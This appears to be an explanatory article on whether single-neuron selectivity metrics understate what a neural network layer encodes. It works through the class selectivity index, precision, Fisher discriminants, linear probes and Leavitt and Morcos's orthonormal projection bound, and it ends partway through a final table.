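# Selectivity of single neurons and of linear combinations of neurons: does single-neuron interpretability understate what a layer encodes?

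## What does it mean for a neuron, or a combination of neurons, to be selective?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (or neurons), and each unit produces one number per input, its activation. A unit is selective if its activation depends strongly on what kind of input the network receives. For example, a unit whose activation is high for photographs of butterflies and near zero for everything else is selective for butterflies, though the network may also represent butterflies in other units.

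Neuroscientists have studied brains one cell at a time for decades, and much of interpretability research (the effort to work out what the parts of a trained network do) adopted the same approach. But one can also add several units together, each with its own weight, and see what the sum responds to. Such a sum can be highly selective even when none of its units is. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) cites neuroscience studies in which experimenters decoded task information accurately from groups of neurons with low individual selectivity. So anyone who inspects a network neuron by neuron may be underestimating what it encodes. Whether they are depends a good deal on what "selective" and "encodes" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

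### Units and directions

Suppose a layer has N units, and we record their activations on M images. The activations form a matrix A with M rows and N columns. Each row holds the layer's response to one image, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the images. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map. Researchers usually average this grid into one number and count the whole map as one unit.

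A linear projection is a weighted sum of the units. For a vector w of N weights, the projection Aw is a column of M numbers, one per image, just like the activations of a single unit. Any measure that applies to a unit therefore also applies to a projection. The layer's activations are points in a space with one axis per unit, and w picks out a direction in that space. Each unit is also a direction, so unit 7 is the projection with a weight of 1 on unit 7 and 0 on all the others. Morcos and colleagues use "single direction" for both cases. To distinguish them, we use "axis-aligned selectivity" for selectivity measured on the units themselves and "projection selectivity" for selectivity measured on a weighted sum.

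Every neuron is also a direction in the layer's activation space, so the most selective direction is always at least as selective as the most selective neuron. The important questions are how much more selective it is and what the difference consists of.

### The class selectivity index

The measure that most of this discussion relies on is the class selectivity index, or SI, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from similar indices in neuroscience. To compute it for one unit, average the unit's activation over all test images of each class. Call the largest of these class means μ_max, and call the average of the remaining class means μ_−max. Then

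SI = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max + ε)

The ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when a unit never activates; *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) sets it to 10⁻⁷. An SI of 0 means the unit responds equally, on average, to every class, and an SI of 1 means it responds to only one.

For example, a unit might have class means of 0.9 for cats, 0.5 for dogs, 0.3 for cars and 0.1 for ships. The largest mean is 0.9 and the other three average 0.3, so the SI is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. An SI of 0.5 means the unit responds three times as strongly to cats as it does, on average, to the other classes. In general, this ratio is (1 + SI) / (1 − SI), so an SI of 0.33 means about twice as strongly and an SI of 0.9 means nineteen times as strongly.

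The same formula applies to a projection, but negative weights can produce negative sums, which can push the index outside the range from 0 to 1. Leavitt and Morcos therefore subtract the lowest value in the column before computing the index. This step matters when searching for the most selective projection in a layer.

Researchers have continued to use SI. For instance, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracks it across the training of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier.

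### Two units, two classes

A weighted sum can score higher than the units it combines. The smallest example has a layer with two units, x and y, and data with two classes, cats and dogs. For simplicity, suppose every cat produces the activations (1, 0.5) and every dog produces (0.5, 1).

| | x | y | 2x − y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dogs | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
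| SI | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit responds to both classes but prefers one. The sum 2x − y responds to cats and gives exactly zero for dogs, because the weights (2, −1) cancel the units' responses to any dog. The layer therefore looks rather unselective when measured unit by unit, although it is as selective as a layer can be along the direction (2, −1).

Unit x alone already separates the two classes, since any response above 0.75 comes from a cat, so the increase in SI from 0.33 to 1 is not a gain in information. SI rises because the weighted sum removes the part of the response that cats and dogs share, and SI is very sensitive to that part. A higher SI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the classes are better separated. Weighted sums can be more useful with real images, whose responses scatter around their class means, because they can separate classes that overlap on every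 single unit.

### Where the index misleads

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of SI, which is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. If a unit's class means were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with almost no scatter around them, one could name the class from its activation nearly every time, yet its SI would be only 0.33. For this reason, they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In their networks, batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, lowered the SI of feature maps but raised their mutual information with class.

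The opposite failure is a high score for a nearly useless unit. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that responds to ten images of cats and to nothing else, including the other 990 cats in the test set. Its mean response to cats is tiny, but its mean response to every other class is zero, so its SI is 1.

A third problem appears when there are many classes. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 classes, and one unit responds equally strongly to fifty of them and not at all to the other 950. If we take any one of the fifty as the preferred class, the unit's average response to the other 999 is about 0.05 of its maximum, so the SI is 0.91. This value indicates high class selectivity, even though the unit cannot distinguish any of its fifty classes from the other forty-nine.

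Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. SI is poor at identifying such units because a unit can have a high SI for one class and nearly the same SI for another. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, found a unit in AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier, with an SI of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, the class with the second-highest mean activation. Such a small gap was typical. In the three hidden layers they examined, the average SI was 0.49, 0.84 and 0.85 for a unit's top class, and 0.46, 0.82 and 0.83 for its runner-up class.

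### The metrics disagree

The main alternative to SI is precision, the share of a unit's N most strongly activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Zhou and colleagues introduced the metric in 2015 with N = 60 and human raters who judged what the images had in common, and they called a unit an "object detector" if its precision exceeded 75%. Later work mostly uses the dataset's own labels instead of raters. Precision gives the ten-cats unit a low score. With ten classes of 1,000 images each and N = 1,000, only ten of the top 1,000 images actually activate the unit. The other 990 are tied at zero and selected more or less at random, so precision is about 0.11, barely above the minimum of 0.1.

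But precision is calculated only from the images that activate a unit most, so it can miss how the unit responds to the rest of a class. Gale and colleagues recorded the responses of another AlexNet unit, number 1199 in layer fc6, to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 95 showed monarch butterflies, so it is a monarch butterfly detector by the 75% standard. However, monarch images produced activations across its entire range, and 72 of them (5.8%) produced an activation of exactly zero, the most common value for the class.

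They also applied two stricter measures. One ranks all the images by activation and takes the share of a class's images that rank above the first image from any other class. This share averaged below 0.25% in every hidden layer they tested, compared with average precisions of roughly 10 to 15%. The other requires that a unit's activations for one class not overlap with its activations for everything else, and no hidden unit met it. However, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, found that between 0 and 10% of hidden units usually met this requirement in small networks they trained on artificial patterns.

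SI can also understate selectivity. Gale and colleagues constructed an artificial unit that responds strongly to every input, and always slightly more strongly to one class. The unit identifies that class without error, but its SI is only 0.06. As in the cats-and-dogs example, though more extremely, SI is low because the shared response is large relative to the difference between classes, even though that difference is perfectly reliable.

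Images that strongly activate a unit do not reliably show what it is selective for either. The same researchers generated such images and asked 333 people whether they could see a recurring object, animal or place in them. At least 80% of the viewers said they could for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in fc6, compared with 59% in the output layer, where training assigns each unit a class. For those few hidden units, what people saw never matched the class with the highest SI in the convolutional layer, and matched it 19% of the time in fc6.

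*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), a longer follow-up, adds measures from signal detection theory and concludes that these networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. It reports that over 99% of the images above unit 1199's threshold are not monarchs, when the threshold is set to best trade off hits against false alarms. That percentage is high partly because only 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs show monarchs. Even if every monarch and just 5% of the other images were above the threshold, there would be about 29 other images for each monarch. It is more informative that the unit's 60 strongest responses include only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs. Precision describes those 60 images accurately but does not measure how the unit responds to the other 1,182 monarchs.

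Gale and colleagues suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in monarchs than in other classes. That seems right, and it shows a limit of all these metrics, which score a unit only against the labels supplied. A unit could respond perfectly to a certain orange-and-black pattern and still score as a mediocre butterfly detector. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, which tests selectivity for classes but not for features.

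Metrics still disagree widely about which units count as selective. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four metrics of face selectivity in a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. An index that requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to objects marked up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective. The other three metrics, all statistical tests, marked at most 3%. When they treated whole feature maps as the units, one of those tests marked the most, up to 35%. Yet when they used each metric to choose 96 feature maps and trained a linear classifier on those maps to tell 100 people apart, accuracy was much the same for all four metrics. This may be partly because the metrics picked many of the same maps.

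### Three things "encodes" can mean

That result only sounds odd if one treats "this layer encodes faces" as a single claim. It can be any of three:

1. A unit shows it. Some single unit's activation distinguishes faces from everything else, by whichever metric one has settled on.
2. A linear readout can recover it. Some weighted sum of the units makes the distinction, even if no unit does. The usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the layer's activations to predict a label.
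3. The network uses it. Later layers depend on the distinction, so that removing it would change what the network does.

A linear readout can recover anything a single unit shows, since a unit is itself a very simple weighted sum. But the network doesn't necessarily use what a readout can recover. In the two-unit example, if the next layer computes only x + y, it receives 1.5 for every cat and every dog. The network then discards the difference between cats and dogs, even though 2x − y recovers it perfectly. High selectivity in a single unit doesn't guarantee that the network uses that unit either. Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time and found that a unit's SI poorly predicted how much the network's performance dropped.

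Single-neuron interpretability draws its conclusions from the selectivity of individual units. It understates what a layer encodes if a linear readout can recover much more information than any unit shows. How much more depends on the metric, because SI and precision can differ widely on the same unit. Single-neuron interpretability gives a wrong picture of how the network works only if the network also uses the information that the units fail to show. A high score for a carefully chosen direction is at most evidence that a readout can recover this information, not that the network uses it.

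## How much more can a weighted sum of neurons reveal than the best single neuron?

For two classes, this question has an exact answer, which depends on how far apart the class averages are on each unit and how the activations scatter around those averages. SI uses only the averages, so it doesn't measure the scatter. For example, a unit that averages 5.1 for cats and 4.9 for dogs has an SI of 0.02 however much its activations vary within each class. It separates cats from dogs reliably if that variation is 0.01, but hardly at all if it is 1.

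A better measure is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. Neuroscientists write it as d′, and we call it the separation. Suppose the classes are equally common and the activations in each are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The best rule is then a threshold halfway between the averages, which classifies a fraction Φ(d′/2) of the images correctly, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A separation of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing, while 1 gives 69%, 2 gives 84% and 4 gives 98%.

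### The formula for two classes

Let Δ be the vector of differences between the class averages, with one entry per unit, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within a class. The diagonal entries of Σ are the units' variances, σ_i², and the other entries measure how much each pair of units varies together. If the two classes have different covariance matrices, one can average them. *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy* (Heller and David, 2022) does this for brain recordings.

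For a projection with weights w, the class averages differ by wᵀΔ and the variance within a class is wᵀΣw. Its squared separation is therefore

d′²(w) = (wᵀΔ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The largest value this can take is ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, at weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. To prove this, let u = Σ^(1/2)w and v = Σ^(−1/2)Δ. The numerator becomes (uᵀv)² and the denominator becomes uᵀu. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (uᵀv)² is at most (uᵀu)(vᵀv), so the ratio is at most vᵀv, which equals ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. The two sides are equal when u is a multiple of v, which means that w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δ. (This assumes that Σ has an inverse, so no unit is an exact combination of the others.)

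Unit i alone has a squared separation of Δ_i²/σ_i². The maximum is taken over all projections, including each single unit, so the best weighted sum does at least as well as the best unit. The size of its advantage varies greatly.

### A hundred weak units

Suppose a layer has 100 units, each with a separation of 0.2 and independent scatter. Each unit alone classifies about 54% of images correctly, barely better than chance. Because the scatter is independent, ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ is the sum of the units' squared separations, 100 × 0.04 = 4. The best weighted sum therefore has a separation of √4 = 2 and classifies about 84% correctly.

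The best weights in this example are all equal, so the readout adds up the units. Adding N units multiplies the difference between the classes by N but the standard deviation only by √N, so the separation grows with √N. With 400 units, the separation would be 4 and accuracy would be 98%.

If each unit averages 5.1 for cats and 4.9 for dogs with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of all 100 averages 510 for cats and 490 for dogs with a standard deviation of 10. Accuracy rises from 54% for a single unit to 84% for the sum, while the SI stays at 0.02. This is the reverse of the earlier cats-and-dogs example.

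The gain also depends on how evenly the units share the signal. If one unit had a squared separation of 4 and the other 99 had none, the best weighted sum would be that one unit. When scatter is independent across units, the best sum's squared separation is between 1 and N times that of the best unit, and it reaches N times only when all the units are equally informative.

### When units vary together

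Scatter is usually not independent across units. Neuroscientists call it noise because a brain cell responds differently each time an animal sees the same thing. An image classifier normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same image, so its "noise" is the variation among images of one class, such as cats that differ in lighting, distance and pose. If many units respond to brightness, their activations will rise and fall together across the cat images.

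Correlated noise can remove most of the benefit of adding units. If every pair of the 100 units has a noise correlation of c = 0.1, the best squared separation is 100 × 0.04 / (1 + 99c), or about 0.37, compared with 4 when the noise is uncorrelated. Accuracy drops from 84% to 62%. More units would hardly help, because the squared separation cannot exceed 0.04/c = 0.4. The shared noise moves all the units in the same direction as the class difference does, so no weighting can remove the noise and keep the difference.

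Suppose instead that half of the units prefer cats and half prefer dogs, with the same correlation of 0.1 between every pair. The best readout subtracts one half from the other, which cancels the shared noise. The squared separation is then 4.4, slightly higher than with independent noise.

*Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (Averbeck, Latham and Pouget, 2006) describes the same pattern for pairs of neurons. Positively correlated noise reduces the information in a pair if both neurons prefer the same stimulus, and generally increases it if their preferences differ. In some intermediate cases it has no effect. So even a complete description of each neuron alone doesn't determine how much the pair encodes.

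Noise correlations that barely affect the information in a pair of neurons can greatly affect the information in a large population. In a model that Averbeck and colleagues discuss, correlations of at most 0.1 change the information in a pair by less than 1%, but reduce the information in a few thousand neurons by a factor of almost 25. The harmful pattern also seems to be common in brains. Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014) write in *Information-limiting correlations* that noise correlations in living animals tend to be positive, and larger between neurons with similar preferences.

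### Neurons with no selectivity of their own

Correlated noise can also make a neuron useful that carries no information by itself. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and their noise correlation is 0.9. The first unit's average differs by 1 between the classes, and the second unit's average is the same for both, so Δ = (1, 0). Anyone inspecting the units one at a time would discard the second. But the formula gives

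ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = 1 / (1 − 0.9²) = 1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.26

The first unit alone has a squared separation of 1. Adding an unselective unit makes the squared separation more than five times as large and raises accuracy from 69% to 87%.

If two units each have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.9, and only the first unit's mean activation differs between the classes, by 1, then the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). The second unit tracks the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.9 times its activation reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the class difference at 1. In a vision model, for example, the first unit might respond to both cats and brightness, and the second only to brightness. For a correlation of ρ, the squared separation is 1/(1 − ρ²), which grows without bound as ρ approaches 1, so there is no general limit on how far a weighted sum can outperform the best single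 neuron.

The next table varies the second unit's class difference and leaves the first unit unchanged. A negative value means the second unit responds more to the other class.

| Second unit's class difference | Best squared separation, independent noise | Best squared separation, noise correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
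| 1 | 2.00 | 1.05 |

When the noise correlation is 0.9, adding a second unit with a selectivity of 0.9, almost as high as the first unit's, doesn't improve the readout, but adding an unselective unit improves it a lot. Choosing the units that are most selective individually would therefore be a poor way to build a readout here.

Neuroscientists call a neuron untuned if its average response doesn't depend on the stimulus. *Untuned but not irrelevant* (Zylberberg, 2017) uses theory and neural recordings to show that untuned neurons can improve a population code, and that this effect doesn't depend on weak tuning that experimenters missed. The paper also identifies conditions in which replacing tuned neurons with untuned ones makes the population more informative. In the table's simple example, replacing a second unit whose class difference is 1 with one whose class difference is 0 raises the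 squared separation from 1.05 to 5.26.

Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017) found something similar in primate prefrontal cortex (*Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles*). They recorded groups of neurons during a spatial memory task and searched for small subsets from which a linear decoder could read the remembered location. Relatively few neurons were enough for nearly the best performance. The chosen subsets often included neurons that were poorly selective for the remembered location but improved decoding through their correlations with the other neurons in the subset.

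However, not every apparently untuned neuron works this way. In *Sucrose intensity coding and decision-making in rat gustatory cortices*, a linear decoder distinguished low from high sugar concentrations with above-chance accuracy using only neurons that had failed a test of selectivity. One explanation considered in the paper is that these neurons fired at slightly different rates for the two concentrations, but too inconsistently to pass the test individually. They would then resemble the hundred weak units, not the unit with Δ = 0. The other explanation is that they encode concentration in the timing of their spikes. The smaller group of selective neurons still carried more information than the larger non-selective group.

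It's also unclear how often correlation produces large gains in practice. In the two-unit example, a decoder that ignores the correlation would put all its weight on the first unit and get a squared separation of 1 instead of 5.26. According to Averbeck and colleagues, most studies of pairs of real neurons found a much smaller loss from ignoring correlations, around 10% of the total information at most. In one exception, a study of a visual relay area, decoders that used synchronous spikes extracted 20–40% more information from the most correlated pairs. But they warn that results for pairs are a poor guide to whole populations, for which good measurements did not yet exist.

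### More than two classes

With many classes, there is no single Δ. The usual approach is Fisher's criterion, which compares how much the class averages spread out along a direction with how much individual images scatter around their own class average:

J(w) = (wᵀS_B w) / (wᵀS_W w)

The between-class scatter S_B is the sum over classes of (μ_j − μ)(μ_j − μ)ᵀ, where μ_j is the average activation vector of class j and μ is the overall average. The within-class scatter S_W is the sum over all images of (x − μ_j)(x − μ_j)ᵀ, where x is an image's activation vector and j is the image's class.

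The tutorial *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems* (2019) derives the best direction by maximizing wᵀS_B w with wᵀS_W w fixed at 1, which is allowed because multiplying w by a constant doesn't change J. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives S_B w = λS_W w, and multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that λ is the value of J at that w. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector of S_W⁻¹S_B with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the maximum of J. With two classes, S_B is a multiple of ΔΔᵀ, and the only direction with a non-zero eigenvalue is Σ⁻¹Δ, as before. *FisherDistill* (2026) uses this two-class version to find the direction that best separates the features of real data from those of generated data.

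The number of useful directions of this kind is also limited. If μ is the average of the C class averages μ_j, the vectors μ_j − μ add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions and at most C − 1 eigenvalues are non-zero. *Weighted Fisher Discriminant Analysis in the Input and Feature Spaces* (2020) also takes into account the number of units d and the number of samples n, and gives the maximum number of directions as the smallest of d, n − 1 and C − 1. Fisher's original problem, described in *Simultaneous model-based clustering and visualization in the Fisher discriminative subspace* (2011), had three species of iris and four measurements per flower, so at most two directions could separate the species' averages.

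For a layer with 512 units and a dataset with ten classes, the limit is nine. Even if all 512 units have a high SI, each unit's ten class averages, once centred, are a combination of the same nine patterns, so the units should not be counted as 512 separate pieces of class information. In the other 503 dimensions of activation space, all ten classes have the same average. A readout can still use these dimensions to cancel noise, just as it can use the untuned unit.

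The direction with the highest J may not be selective for any one class. If the classes are cats, dogs, cars and ships, it might separate animals from vehicles but give cats and dogs nearly the same value. To find the best direction for cats alone, one can apply the two-class formula with cats as one class and everything else as the other.

The analysis so far considers only differences between average responses, but classes can differ in other ways. Averbeck and colleagues mention an extreme case in which two stimuli produce identical average responses in a pair of neurons, but the noise correlation is positive for one stimulus and negative for the other. Since Δ is zero, the formula gives zero separation. A readout that multiplies the two neurons' deviations from their averages could still distinguish the stimuli, though not perfectly. So ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ limits the separation a weighted sum can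 achieve by this measure, but not what the layer encodes.

### Linear probes

Researchers who study neural networks usually train a linear probe instead of computing Σ⁻¹Δ. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compute softmax(Wh + b) from a layer's activations h, which gives one probability per class. Each row of W is a direction in the activation space. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network unchanged. The training problem is convex, so the probe can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

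If two classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, a probe with enough training data converges to the direction Σ⁻¹Δ. Otherwise, the probe may find a direction that classifies better than Σ⁻¹Δ, because training optimizes its predictions directly, while Σ⁻¹Δ depends only on means and covariances.

Alain and Bengio trained probes on averaged feature maps throughout ResNet-50. Their error on validation images was 99% for the raw pixels, 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The decline was almost perfectly steady, although training doesn't directly reward linear separability in intermediate layers.

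This result reflects a change in the form of the information about the class, not an increase in its amount. Each layer computes its activations from the previous one, so information about the image can be lost along the way but never added. Alain and Bengio compare this to a picture of a lion and a printout of the raw bytes of the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can recognise the lion quickly only from the picture. A probe measures how much a layer encodes in a form that a weighted sum can use.

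A probe's score also doesn't measure how much of a layer's information the network learned to encode. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probes on layers with random, untrained weights reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Random layers can make classes easier to separate, so control tests are necessary before crediting a good probe score to training.

Researchers now use the same method on language models. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting security flaws in code, describes the usual setup as a probe after each layer that predicts a simple property of the input, such as the number of lines of code.

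### Too many units and too few examples

The formulas so far assume that Δ and Σ are known exactly. Researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of examples, which can make weighted sums look far better than they are.

The problem is worst when units outnumber examples. If a layer has N units and the dataset has at most N + 1 images, some weighted sum with a threshold will almost always fit any labelling of those images perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe on 2,048 units with 2,000 training images could therefore reach 100% training accuracy and have learned nothing. Fisher's criterion fails in the same situation, because there are directions along which the sampled images of each class don't vary. S_W then has no inverse and J can be infinite. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019) notes that the eigenvalue problem can be solved without inverting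 S_W, but this doesn't make up for the lack of data.

The problem can remain even when there are more images than units. Suppose 100 units carry no information about two classes, and a researcher estimates the best weighted sum from 100 images of each class. For normally distributed activations, the estimated squared separation will average about 4.1, which is as large as the true value for the hundred weak units, although the true value here is zero. The estimate for the best single unit will be only about 0.15. A researcher who took these estimates at face value would wrongly conclude that the layer encodes a great deal of information that single neurons don't reveal. With 1,000 images per class, the estimate for the weighted sum falls to about 0.2, and with 10,000 it falls to about 0.02.

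Rare classes are a problem even in huge datasets. The AlexNet layer with the supposed butterfly detector has 4,096 units, but the dataset had only 1,241 photographs of monarchs. Choosing the best direction for monarchs and measuring it on the same photographs would inflate its squared separation by roughly 4,096/1,241, or 3.3, through chance alone.

The standard remedy is to choose the weights on one set of examples and measure the separation on another. This removes the false gains but tends to understate the true value, because the estimated weights are worse than the best ones. In Heller and David's simulations of 100 neurons, the full formula severely underestimated the separation on new data for most sample sizes. Reducing the number of dimensions first helps. Alain and Bengio recommend averaging feature maps or using a random subset of the units, since the early layers of Inception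 v3, another image classifier, have a few million features each.

Heller and David reduce the data to two dimensions, Δ and the direction in which the noise is largest, and find the best weights within that plane. In their simulations, the method gave much more accurate estimates from small samples. They also tested it on 52 neurons from a ferret's auditory cortex, with 50 repetitions of each sound. It outperformed a readout that used only Δ at distinguishing a burst of noise from the same burst with a faint tone in it, because part of the shared noise lay along Δ and the second dimension helped to cancel it. The two readouts performed about equally well at distinguishing two bursts about an octave apart, where the class difference was large and the shared noise did not lie along it.

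## How is the upper bound on class selectivity computed, and is it a true bound?

Fisher's criterion identifies the best weighted sum exactly, but its values are on a different scale from SI, so they aren't directly comparable to the SI of single units. Leavitt and Morcos needed a comparable measure because they had trained image classifiers with a penalty on the SI of the units and wanted to know whether the selectivity had disappeared or had only moved to other directions. They searched each layer for the linear projection with the highest SI and called the result an upper bound on the selectivity that a projection could recover.

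### The procedure

For each layer of each trained network, they took these steps:

1. Run the validation images through the network and record the layer's activations in a matrix A_val. There were 5,000 validation images for CIFAR10, a dataset with ten classes, and 10,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.
2. Look for an N × N matrix W that minimises 1 − SI(A_val W), subject to the condition WᵀW = I.
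3. Subtract the lowest value in each column of A_val W from that column before computing SI.
4. Adjust W with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001. Stop after 3,500 steps, or earlier if the loss changes by less than 10⁻⁶ for ten steps.
5. Multiply the activations for the test images by the same W, shift each column again by its own lowest value, and compute the SI of each column.

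Leavitt and Morcos don't define the SI of a whole matrix. They probably mean the average SI of its columns, since they also summarise a layer by averaging the SI of its units.

Scoring W on new images in the last step is a good safeguard against chance gains, because W has many free parameters and is fit to only 10,000 images. The widest layers of ResNet18, one of their networks, have 512 units, which gives W 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free parameters.

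### Keeping the axes perpendicular

The condition WᵀW = I makes W orthonormal, meaning each column has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Multiplying the activations by W then rotates them without stretching them, replacing the N units with N new perpendicular axes for the same space.

Leavitt and Morcos require the columns of W to be orthonormal to rule out what they call a degenerate solution. Without this condition, if one direction were more selective than all the others, making every column a copy of it would maximise the mean selectivity.

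Adam can't easily respect such a condition, because it changes each number in W separately and almost any small change makes the columns slightly oblique. Leavitt and Morcos used a toolbox by Mario Lezcano-Casado, whose method appears in *Trivializations for Gradient-Based Optimization on Manifolds* (2019). The idea is to describe the permitted matrices by a set of numbers that can take any values, and to optimise those numbers instead. *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction* (2021) gives the form that this takes for orthonormal matrices:

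W = exp(B), where Bᵀ = −B

Here exp is the matrix exponential, I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …. Because Bᵀ = −B, the transpose of exp(B) is exp(−B), so WᵀW = exp(−B) exp(B) = I for any such B. Adam can therefore change the entries above the diagonal of B freely, and those below it follow from Bᵀ = −B. With two units, the only free number is θ, and W is a rotation by the angle θ.

Lezcano-Casado (2020) points out in *Curvature-Dependent Global Convergence Rates for Optimization on Manifolds of Bounded Geometry* that the method makes sense only if the map reaches every point in the space being searched. The exponential reaches every rotation but no reflections, which doesn't matter here because swapping two columns turns any reflection into a rotation with the same mean SI.

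The toolbox may have been GeoTorch, a library that gives a layer orthonormal columns with one line of code. Its developers ask users to cite the 2019 paper.

The main practical drawback is computing time. According to *Infeasible Deterministic, Stochastic, and Variance-Reduction Algorithms for Optimization under Orthogonality Constraints* (2023), each gradient requires the exponential of a matrix with twice as many rows and columns as W. *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction* reports that a laptop processor takes 100 milliseconds for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and 800 for a 2,000 × 2,000 one. If the time keeps growing at that rate, 3,500 steps would take about six minutes for a layer of 512 units and more than two days for a layer of 4,096.

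### A search can stop too early

An upper bound on projection selectivity should be a number that no linear projection can exceed. Leavitt and Morcos don't examine whether this is true of their result. The analysis from here on is our own and relies mostly on the definitions already given.

One problem is that gradient descent finds a W that no small rotation improves, which isn't necessarily the best W. Each axis has a preferred class, and there are many ways to assign classes to axes. Switching an axis's preference from cats to ships might eventually raise the mean SI but lower it along the way, in which case gradient descent would keep the preference for cats.

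Using the exponential can make this worse. *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction* says that the exponential severely changes the optimisation landscape, and gives an example in which a function that is linear in W becomes much more complicated as a function of B. One remedy is to restart the map from the current W every so often, which Lezcano-Casado calls dynamic trivialization, but this doesn't guarantee that the search finds the best W either.

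The maximum is at least as high as the score of any W that a search finds. So on the validation images, the procedure gives a lower bound on the maximum, and it gives the maximum itself only if the search finds the best W. Even then, the scores on the test images may be below the maximum for those images, since a different W might suit them better.

### Perpendicular axes and single directions

Even if the search finds the best W, its score bounds only the mean SI of a full set of N perpendicular axes, so a single direction can score much higher.

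Consider a layer with two units. Unit x is 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog. Unit y responds only to brightness, and is 1 for half of the images in each class and 0 for the other half. The SI of x is 1 and the SI of y is 0, so the mean is 0.5. If we rotate the axes by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees and shift each column by its minimum, the two new axes have an SI of

cos θ / (cos θ + sin θ) and sin θ / (cos θ + sin θ)

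These always add up to 1, so the mean is 0.5 for every rotation. The procedure would therefore give an upper bound of 0.5 for a layer that contains a perfectly selective neuron.

Axes that are not perpendicular can also do better than this. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have an SI of 1 and 0.91, with a mean of 0.95. They are nearly copies of each other, which Leavitt and Morcos wanted to prevent. But non-perpendicular axes are not always redundant. In the earlier cats-and-dogs example, every cat produced (1, 0.5) and every dog (0.5, 1). A pure cat detector and a pure dog detector would produce these activations if each unit received all of one detector's output and half of the other's. The weighted sums that recover the two detectors are 2x − y and 2y − x (up to a constant factor). These directions are 143 degrees apart, so no rotation of the perpendicular axes contains both.

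This matters because Leavitt and Morcos were concerned that a network might use a rotation or some other linear transformation to keep its selectivity in a form that the penalty doesn't measure. Searching over orthonormal matrices can undo a rotation, but not a transformation that stretches the space or mixes the units unevenly.

The "degenerate" solution would have been useful here. Without the orthonormality condition, the search finds the highest SI of any single direction. An invertible linear transformation of the layer can't change that maximum, because it doesn't change the set of possible weighted sums of the layer's units. This maximum is the bound we need to determine whether any selective direction exists. The orthonormal version addresses how selective the layer's axes could be on average after the best rotation.

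The bound also doesn't cover sets with more directions than the layer has units. Such sets can't be orthonormal, because an N-dimensional space has at most N mutually perpendicular directions.

### What the shift does to the index

The other difficulty is the subtraction in steps 3 and 5. Write a for the largest class mean in a column, b for the average of the other class means and m for the column's lowest value. Leaving out the small constant ε, the shifted index is

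SI_shifted = (a − b) / (a + b − 2m)

The units in these networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a unit's lowest value m is either zero or positive. If m is zero, the shift changes nothing. If m is positive, the shift reduces the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, so SI rises even without combining units.

The projections therefore score higher partly by construction. The identity matrix is orthonormal and leaves the units unchanged, so on the validation images the best W must score at least as high as the shifted units, which score at least as high as the unshifted ones. Leavitt and Morcos found higher SI in the projections throughout and rightly called this expected. Only the size of the difference is informative, and it combines the effects of the rotation and the shift.

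The cats-and-dogs example shows how misleading that combination can be:

| Axes | SI of first axis | SI of second axis | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units x and y, no shift | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
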